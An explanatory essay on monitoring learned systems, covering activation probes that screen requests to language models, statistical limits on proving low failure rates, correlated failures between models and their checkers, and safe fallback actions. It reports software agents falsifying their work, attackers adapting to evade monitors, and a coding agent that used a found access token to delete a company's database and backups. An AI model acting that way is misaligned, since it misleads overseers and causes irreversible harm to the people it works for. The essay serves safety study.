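Developers of language models mostly use probes to detect dangerous requests. A separate language model can also do this, but it is expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from the AI developer Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the running cost. A probe costs almost nothing because it uses activations the main model has already computed.

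They trained their probes on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people who had tried to get past an earlier set of safeguards. The best linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked better, slightly outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

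A probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined its scores for the model's activation vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe that used a plain average did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. If a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens that each score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues also tried taking the highest value of a running average in which each new token counts for half. In this example, that average reaches 0.999 by the end of the harmful passage.

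These tests did not include attackers who knew about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues stress that developers need to test against such attackers before relying on the probes, particularly if they use a probe to select which prompts go to a stronger classifier.

Google now uses probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so the researchers designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead of an average over the whole prompt. The best probes matched a Gemini model acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

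Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides clear cases and passes those with intermediate scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. Their new techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss many errors. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether probes could detect software agents that falsify their work. The researchers replayed recorded runs of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a linear probe to that model's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but when the researchers limited false alarms to 2% of an agent's neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At a 1% limit, it caught 18.9%. Because the probe used GLM's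 activations, the result does not establish how well a probe would have worked on the Gemini agents' own activations.

The contrast with the LiDAR study probably arises because a language model has to represent what a request means in order to answer it, so a probe can often find that meaning in the activations. When a perception network misses a pedestrian, its activations may contain little trace of the pedestrian. A probe that recognises requests for weapons may therefore be no better at detecting a language model's unintended errors than a LiDAR monitor is at detecting a perception network's.

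### How the evidence bears on the five views

The experiments partly support the statistical approach, because activations often contain information about errors. Calibration could hold the miss rate to 5% in any of these systems, but on the LiDAR network this would mean rejecting about three-quarters of good frames.

None of these monitors caught every error at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Cheng, who helped to invent pattern monitors, also co-wrote *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, which concludes that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees. Engineers who want a deterministic guarantee therefore have good reason to keep latent scores out of the proof, which both runtime assurance and limits on permitted actions allow them to do.

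A latent monitor is easier to justify as one layer among several, but each layer adds false alarms. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined caught errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of images separately and on 9.7% together, so they often caught different errors. Their false alarms also often fell on different images, with rates of 15.9%, 15.0% and 6.6% separately and 31.1% together.

### An experiment that would settle the question for one component

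General results cannot show whether a particular statistic works on a particular network. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could find out as follows:

1. They freeze the network and the statistic, and define a dangerous error by what it does to the aircraft, such as taking it beyond its permitted offset.
2. They record separate runs in all the conditions of intended use, and label the errors with an accurate independent measurement of position.
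3. They use some of the runs to set a threshold that stops no more than, say, 1 safe run in 100, then count misses and false alarms on the others.
4. They compare dangerous and safe runs within each kind of weather and time of day, so that a monitor gets no credit for merely recognising rain. They put a monitor that reads only the image through the same test.
5. People who know how the monitor works search for dangerous errors with ordinary scores.

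If the monitor missed none of 59 new dangerous errors, or only one of 93, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 5% of dangerous errors in that mix of conditions. If it did no better than the image monitor, they would have no reason to read the activations. One dangerous error with an ordinary score would disprove the claim that the monitor catches every such error at that threshold, but failing to find one would not prove the claim.

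## How low a failure rate can be shown, and does it hold in deployment?

Any failure rate that engineers claim for a monitored system rests on a record of trials, and the length of that record limits the claim. If the record contains no failures, the limit follows from a simple rule:

> After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. When p is 3 ÷ n, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is even lower for higher failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" in this sense measures how severely the trials would have tested an unsafe system. It is not a 95% probability that the system is safe.

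Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed by more than half. The trials also have to be independent. The 500 images from one 20-second taxi run share the same light and stretch of runway, so they may count for little more than one trial.

To show that an aircraft meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The target for cars is less demanding. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show that a self-driving car is about that safe, its makers would need some 300 million miles without a fatal accident. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100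 or even 1,000 times safer.

### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Two 1993 papers made this case for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

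Engineers can repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, but this may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

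Another possible shortcut is to measure two programs separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably not detect the difference.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, if the observer starts with no other information. A good record with earlier products helps less than developers might expect. If a method has succeeded on all five previous projects, the same kind of calculation gives it a 6 in 7 chance of succeeding on the next.

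They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can show that it has not. The same applies when developers retrain a network on the cases it got wrong. The old record describes the old network, so without some argument that the new one is at least as good, the count of failure-free operation starts again from zero.

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing its owners can afford. They deny having set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though other authors often cite their work for one.

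### What prior evidence adds

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. Standard methods need a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, but assessors rarely know enough to specify one. If they choose a convenient distribution instead, that choice may influence the answer more than the tests do, especially when there have been no failures.

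Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor might say only "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. For a record without failures, the result is:

> Confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

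Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, where ε is lower than p. The pessimistic prior puts all of that confidence at ε and the remaining probability just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, an assessor using the 3/n rule needs 30,000 trials without a failure. The table shows how many the conservative method needs.

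| Prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing by almost three-quarters, but weak evidence does not reduce it. Even with this method, testing to the aviation target remains impractical. An assessor who was already 90% confident in a failure rate of one per 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident in a rate of one per billion hours.

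Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aviation works around this limit. If assessors are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n failure-free hours can support a prediction of about 10n more. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to begin, and each year of failure-free flying then supports the prediction for the next. Critics object that early passengers bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but reply that the estimated risk is low enough at every stage.

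This argument depends on the initial 95%, which comes from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing part of the prior confidence on simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop. Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore help in assessing a verified switch or gate, but an assessor has little reason to be strongly confident in a latent statistic before the tests. Even for simple guards, the prior is partly guesswork. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

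### Why a monitor's miss rate takes so long to measure

A monitor's miss rate can be measured only on dangerous errors, which good engineering makes rare. Suppose the taxiing network makes a dangerous error on 1 run in 1,000. To show a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 dangerous errors, all caught by the monitor, and collecting them takes about 3 million runs. If a better network makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, engineers need about 30 million runs to show the same miss rate.

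Measuring the network and the monitor separately and multiplying the results doesn't let engineers show a lower rate of harm than they could by testing the whole system on the same runs. Suppose they record N runs and the network makes an error on a fraction q of them, giving qN errors. If the monitor catches them all, its miss rate is at most about 3 ÷ qN. Multiplying by q gives at most about 3 ÷ N undetected errors per run, which is the same figure they would get by treating the whole system as a black box and counting N runs without an undetected error.

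Measuring the monitor separately therefore saves time only if engineers can produce errors faster than they occur naturally. A simulator can quickly generate 3,000 errors by adding rain, glare or dirt on the lens. But the resulting miss rate applies only to simulated errors, and the dangerous errors on a real runway may come from causes nobody thought to simulate.

The 2011 review notes that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt is then about the testing equipment and the method for judging whether each result was correct. For example, if the software that labels errors overlooks 1 dangerous error in 100, and the monitor misses only those same errors, the measured miss rate will be zero however many simulations are run, while the true rate is 1%.

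### How a small rate grows

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million decisions lead to 100 expected failures. At 25 images a second, the taxiing network makes a million estimates in about 11 hours. Butler and Finelli worked backwards from a target failure rate for a control system that processes 10 inputs a second. To keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, the system can fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion.

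The expected number of failures is 100 whether or not they are independent, but the harm may depend on how they are spaced. The next image corrects an isolated bad position estimate, but 100 bad estimates in a row last 4 seconds, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second travels 20 metres in that time.

A software agent often can't correct a mistake at the next step, as a vision system might with its next image. If it sends a payment to the wrong account, later correct decisions may not bring the money back. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and a gate wrongly admits 1 in 10,000 of them. The company should expect 100 bad calls a day. Reducing this to one a year would require a rate of 1 in 365 million, and demonstrating that rate would take about 1.1 billion calls without a wrong admission, or three years of use. At any volume of use, showing a rate of at most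 one failure a year takes about three years without a failure.

### What a change of conditions does to a calibrated rate

These figures apply to the conditions in which engineers collected the record. A conformal threshold that limits misses to 1% does so for new errors that are exchangeable with the recorded ones. After a distribution shift, the true miss rate may be higher or lower, and inspecting the monitor's code and threshold will not reveal the change.

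The total variation distance, which appeared as the third term in the bound for the taxiing aircraft, limits the damage, because the chance of a miss cannot change by more than this distance:

> Miss rate in use ≤ calibrated miss rate + total variation distance

With a calibrated rate of 1% and a distance of 0.05, the miss rate in use is at most 6%. For example, of 1,000 dangerous errors in use, 950 might resemble the recorded ones and 50 might be of a new kind. The monitor would miss about 1% of the familiar errors, which is 9 or 10, and may miss all 50 new ones, for a total of about 60.

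Here the shift contributes five-sixths of the bound. Stricter calibration cannot remove that part, because even a monitor that missed no recorded errors could miss 5% in use. Claiming a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires a distance below 0.001.

Engineers seldom know this distance in advance because it depends on errors that have not happened yet. To estimate it in a trial period, they would need many errors from actual use. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 errors, none of a new kind, to show that new kinds make up less than 1 in 1,000. Engineers who had that many could measure the miss rate directly and would not need the distance.

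The distance also depends on what is compared. Two cameras with slightly different sensor noise may produce images that a computer can always tell apart, so the distance between the two sets of images is close to 1 even if the difference is harmless. For the miss rate, comparing the monitor's scores on dangerous errors is enough. Those scores are easier to compare than whole images, but they still have to come from labelled errors.

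### Allowing for a limited shift

If engineers assume a limit on the shift, they can build it into a conformal threshold. To keep misses below 6% with a distance of up to 0.05, they calibrate to 1%, which takes at least 99 recorded errors and causes more false alarms. Alternatively, they can assume that no kind of error becomes more than, say, twice as common as in the record. The miss rate can then at most double, so they calibrate to half of their target. This works better for very low rates because the allowance shrinks with the target, but the assumption rules out any kind of error that the record does not contain.

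The guarantee holds if the assumed limit is correct. Methods that adjust the threshold as they run don't need an assumed limit, but they do need reliable feedback about recent errors. They can also go wrong, as when false-alarm rates drifted upwards in the robot tests.

Runtime monitors can also account for uncertainty in their data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* describes a monitor for situations such as an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. It uses a Markov model, which lists the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. The monitor learns a range for each probability instead of a single value and bases its alarm on the worst case within the ranges. Rarely visited states have few recorded examples, so their ranges stay wide and the monitor assigns them a higher risk.

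In a test with two robots, a monitor that used single values underestimated the risk for almost half of the recorded sequences, while a monitor that used ranges almost never did. The monitor with ranges also missed fewer dangers than an ideal monitor in every smaller test except a simplified board game. On the largest airport models, no method gave estimates close to the ideal ones. The ranges account for uncertainty from limited data, but not for shift between training and deployment. They narrow as data accumulate, so a monitor trained on a million summer landings would give narrow ranges for summer traffic and could give equally narrow but wrong ones in winter.

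### Testing the assumptions while the system runs

Engineers may be able to detect a shift even if they cannot predict its size. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes monitors that check whether the assumptions behind a design-time proof still hold. Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed. The proof that the vehicle won't lose the pipeline or hit an obstacle assumes that it responds to commands as the model predicts and that the networks reading its sonar make only limited errors. A strong current could break the first assumption, and murky water could break the second.

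In their design, each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds, and a logical formula combines the estimates. The formula leaves out assumptions that do not matter at the time. Once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, for instance, it no longer matters whether the detector overlooks obstacles. The combined estimate is meant to be a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. The formula cannot just multiply the estimates, because the assumptions are not independent. Murky water, for example, can make several of them fail together, and the product would then be lower than the true probability that they all hold.

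Ruchkin and colleagues proposed this as a plan and reported no measurements. They acknowledge that the vehicle cannot observe its true distance from an obstacle, so its monitors have to infer from sonar whether the sonar is reliable. Each monitor needs its own calibration, and a new kind of shift could make that calibration wrong too. The proposal is most convincing for assumptions that an independent instrument can check, such as the vehicle's response to commands.

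### Separate rates for separate conditions

Some shifts change only how often familiar conditions occur. If a network fails on 1 run in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in fog, its overall failure rate depends mostly on how often it runs in fog.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, constructs an example in which a pooled accident rate misleads. Five cars drive 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. The pooled estimate of the accident rate falls, but an estimate that keeps the conditions separate rises. Popov's figures imply a rise from about 2.3 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. This happens because the cars drove about a quarter of their miles in the most dangerous conditions, which the assessor had expected to make up only a tenth, and that outweighed the lack of accidents. The result assumes that the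 test miles are a fair sample of future driving. If the testers had chosen difficult roads on purpose, the assessor should not have changed the expected mix of conditions.

Pooled figures show the same weakness on real data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a network that finds people in images from car cameras. It found 65% of about 24,650 people overall and did equally well on clear days, but it found 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases in fog, their method's estimate of 25% has a wide margin of uncertainty, but 5 out of 22 would be very unlikely if the true figure were 65%.

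Engineers can respond to such results by keeping the system out of fog or by collecting more data in fog. The method updates its estimates as new evidence arrives, including evidence from shadow mode, in which a network runs on a real vehicle without controlling it. Estimating a separate failure rate for each situation takes much more data, though. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, define 1,024 combinations, and showing a failure rate of at most 1% in each would take about 300,000 failure-free trials in total. Herd and colleagues also assume that the rate within each situation stays constant, and they acknowledge that their overall figure cannot account for situations nobody has met or imagined.

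### The rates that current evidence can support

The tests of latent monitors described so far mostly contain between a hundred and a thousand dangerous errors. If a monitor catches every error, a test with a hundred errors can show that its miss rate is at most about 3%, and a test with a thousand can show at most about 0.3%. In practice the monitors missed many errors, so the lowest miss rate that can currently be justified for a latent monitor is about a few per cent, for errors like the recorded ones. If a network fails on 1 run in 1,000, a 5% miss rate leaves 50 errors undetected in a million runs.

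An airline fleet could do better by running the network in shadow mode, where it does not steer the aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft each taxied ten times a day, a network that failed on 1 run in 1,000 would make 10 dangerous errors a day. In 300 days the fleet would record 3,000 errors, enough to show that the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000, and therefore that at most one run in a million has an undetected error. The aircraft would need an accurate independent measurement of position to label the errors, and the developers could not retrain the network or change the monitor during that time. Using runs at real airports in real weather would remove the mismatch with a simulator, but not the risk that conditions will be different the next year.

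The same fleet would need about 800 years to show a rate of one undetected error per billion runs. For rates that low, engineers need an argument that does not depend on counting the network's errors, such as a proof that a switch and fallback work whatever the network outputs. Statistical evidence is still useful for checking the proof's assumptions, including those about braking performance and sensor error.

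## Do the monitor and the component fail together?

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of a network and its monitor to find how often both fail only if the two fail independently. Building them separately does not ensure independence, because the same runs may be hard for both.

### The difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why. They imagined all the programs that people might write for a task and gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams write their programs without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)², so their failures on any one input are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. The joint failure rate is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs:

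> Average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to parts built by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. For two such parts, A and B:

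> Probability that both fail = (failure rate of A × failure rate of B) + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each part fails on a random 10% of the hard inputs and on no others. Each part then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 1 input in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of 1 in a million that we would get by multiplying their failure rates. If A fails, the input must be hard, so B's chance of failing rises from 0.1% to 10%.

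Making the monitor and the component more reliable does not make their failures independent. Both may almost never fail, yet still tend to fail together because the same few cases are hard for both. If each instead failed independently on a random 10% of cases, their failures would be independent despite the high rate.

The covariance can also be negative. If the 1% of cases that are hard for A were all easy for B, and vice versa, the two would never fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini thought in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that nobody could yet justify assuming this for a real system.

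### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

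The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers overlooked one of these two cases. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

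Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of combining several program versions, and some of his former students objected that the experiment's programming process was casual, its testing inadequate and its task small. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also noted that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, using a development method close to the critics' own, had also rejected independence. That largely answers the objection about method. But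 students wrote the programs in all of these experiments, so the results may not carry over to professional teams.

Combining programs helped even though their failures were linked. When Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to 40 in a million. With independent failures, it would have fallen to about 1 in a million. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain does not justify a claim about a particular group.

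Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a smaller improvement than with the students' programs, although 68% of the groups never failed.

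### What a latent monitor shares with its network

Knight and Leveson's students shared a specification and some of their education. A latent monitor shares much more with the network it watches:

| What they share | How it can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens hides the centreline, but the image still looks like an ordinary stretch of runway. |
| Early layers | They discard the difference between paint and fresh tar, so neither the later layers nor the monitor can use it. |
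| Training data | Some images have wrong position labels. The network learns the error, and the monitor treats the resulting activations as normal. |
| Designers' blind spots | Nobody thought of reflections on a wet runway, so they appear in neither the training images nor the monitor's tests. |
| Hardware | The processor stalls, so the steering command goes out of date and no alarm sounds. |

Sharing an input with the network does not always make the monitor worse. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images is meant to work best on the inputs where the network is most likely to fail. If heavy rain both causes network errors and raises the monitor's score, the covariance between their failures is negative.

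The box monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images rejected the network's wrong answers more often than its right ones when the images were uncorrupted, but less often under severe noise. On the noisy images, rejecting the same number of answers at random would have caught about twice as many of the network's errors.

A miss rate measured on artificial errors may not reflect this dependence. Suppose engineers inject errors evenly across all runs, 5% of which take place in low sun. If the monitor misses 2% of the errors in ordinary light and 60% in low sun, its average miss rate is about 5%. But if low sun also causes 80% of the network's real errors, the monitor will miss about 48% of the real errors.

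### Shared sensor processing

Software between the sensor and the network can also affect both the network and the monitor, as the A330 accident near Learmonth showed. The faulty filter that Littlewood and Rushby describe processed measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Running several programs gives little protection if they all receive the same bad data.

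On the taxiing aircraft, the image software might repeat the last good frame whenever the camera drops one. If the camera then freezes, the network keeps outputting the aircraft's position from several seconds ago. The monitor's score stays normal because the repeated image looks ordinary. Giving the monitor its own network would not help if that network received the same frames. A simple check of when the camera took each frame would reveal the fault.

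### When one language model checks another

Developers often use one language model to check another, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

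Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models shared more errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may get past a model used as a checker.

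Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events probably do not explain the difference, because they create some correlation among human forecasters too.

A checker that compares another model's answer with its own misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. Its miss rate therefore depends on how often it is wrong when the other model is wrong, and how often the two then agree. Suppose two models each answer 10% of four-choice questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, the checker is also wrong on 10% of the other model's errors and picks the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, so it misses 3.3% of the errors. If it is instead wrong on half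 of the other model's errors and agrees in 60% of those cases, it misses 30%. Kim and colleagues' 60% is only the rate of agreement, so developers have to measure how often the checker is wrong when the other model is wrong for their own pair of models.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was strongest when the judge and the model came from the same company. They recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on questions with known answers.

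Adding models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any of the 15 disagreed would therefore miss few errors, though it would probably stop many correct answers.

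### Ways to reduce shared failures

A second sensor removes some obvious common causes of failure. For example, dirt on a camera lens does not affect GPS. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that using different sensors reduces shared physical failures without guaranteeing that processing mistakes are independent. If engineers used a faulty runway survey both to label the network's training images and to program the GPS monitor, the network and the monitor would put the centreline in the same wrong place.

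Checks based on physics do not depend on training data. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second moves at most 0.2 metres between images taken 25 times a second. If the network's position estimate jumps by 3 metres between two images, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. But the check misses an error that grows slowly, or one present from the start of the run, as when the network follows a strip of tar.

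The evidence for separate data and separate teams is weaker. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked at universities 3,000 miles apart and still made the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all five. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt wording.

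Littlewood and Miller's model suggests choosing a monitor for the cases it handles well, not just for how different its design looks from the network's. If the network often fails in low sun, the monitor should work reliably there. The monitor also has to be reliable overall, because one that fails often can make the pair less safe even if its design is very different.

Separating teams can also have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

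### Measuring dependence before giving credit

Engineers can measure dependence by running two layers on the same cases and counting the failures they share. Nogueira and colleagues compare this count with the number expected under independence:

> Expected shared failures = failures of A × failures of B ÷ number of cases

Suppose two monitors each miss 50 of the network's 1,000 dangerous errors. If their misses were independent, about 2 or 3 errors would get past both monitors, and rarely more than 7. If 25 get past both, the pair's miss rate is 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected under independence. Adding the second monitor then halves the remaining risk instead of reducing it by a factor of 20.

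The second monitor therefore improves safety only by catching errors that the first one misses. Such errors are slow to collect. If the network makes a dangerous error on 1 run in 1,000 and the first monitor misses 5% of these errors, collecting 100 missed errors takes about 2 million runs.

Engineers should also compare failures within each condition, such as rain or low sun. Littlewood and colleagues suggest multiplying the two failure rates within each condition, then averaging the products, weighted by how often each condition occurs. An assessor should normally reject any claimed joint failure rate below this average, because some cases within each condition are still harder than others. In the example with 1% hard cases, the method gives the correct 1 in 10,000 if engineers have identified the hard cases. Otherwise it gives 1 in a million, the same as multiplying the overall failure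 rates.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for very low failure rates, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent. An assessor can instead state how much doubt remains about independence. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) consider two channels that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If the assessor is 90% sure that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would, a conservative upper bound on the probability that both fail on a given demand is about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000.

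They also calculated how many demands without a failure would support a claim of 1 in a million for channels with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An assessor with a 10% doubt needs 43,667, while one with a 1% doubt needs only 1,055. A doubt as low as 1% would be hard to defend for a latent monitor that reads the same camera as its network.

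## Is there a safe action, and time to take it?

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe action exists and there is time to take it. The second term of the accounting rule, which covers failed or late fallbacks, depends on both.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A safe state must stay safe without the component that has just failed. Sinha and colleagues therefore define a recovery set as a group of states that the system never leaves while it follows a simple policy using only its remaining reliable measurements. A stopped aircraft qualifies because it can hold its brakes without an estimate of its position on the runway.

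The right safe state can depend on what the system was doing. In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a drone was landing when its vision system failed. They had the drone climb away into open space, which it could do using only its orientation and speed. A controller designed as if the vision system always worked crashed the drone.

| System | Safe action after an alarm | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
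| Nuclear reactor | Shut down | The fuel still gives off heat, so cooling has to continue |
| Taxiing aircraft | Brake to a stop | It may have too little room, or block the runway |
| Aircraft in flight | Fly on with a simpler controller and land | The fallback may have to work for hours |
| Car in fast traffic | Slow down and leave the road | It may have to cross other lanes, and traffic behind may hit it |
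| Software agent | Block further actions | Earlier actions may be irreversible |

A fallback for an aircraft in flight usually has to do much of the main controller's job until the aircraft lands. The F-16's ground-collision system has an easier task because it performs one brief manoeuvre. A car leaving a motorway has to find the edge of the road and check that the next lane is clear. If the failed network located lanes and other vehicles, the fallback needs another way to locate them.

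### Stopping an agent does not undo its actions

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single request deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. An alarm raised after that request would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

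The cloud provider, Railway, already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its website's dashboard, Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. But the agent had found an access token and used a programming interface that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes, extended the 48-hour window to that interface.

This change makes the monitor's task much easier, because it can flag a bad deletion the next day instead of before the request goes through. The remedy does not work for a delivered email or a payment that the recipient has withdrawn. The system has to hold emails and payments before releasing them, as some gates that limit an agent's actions do.

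### Measuring whether an alarm is worth acting on

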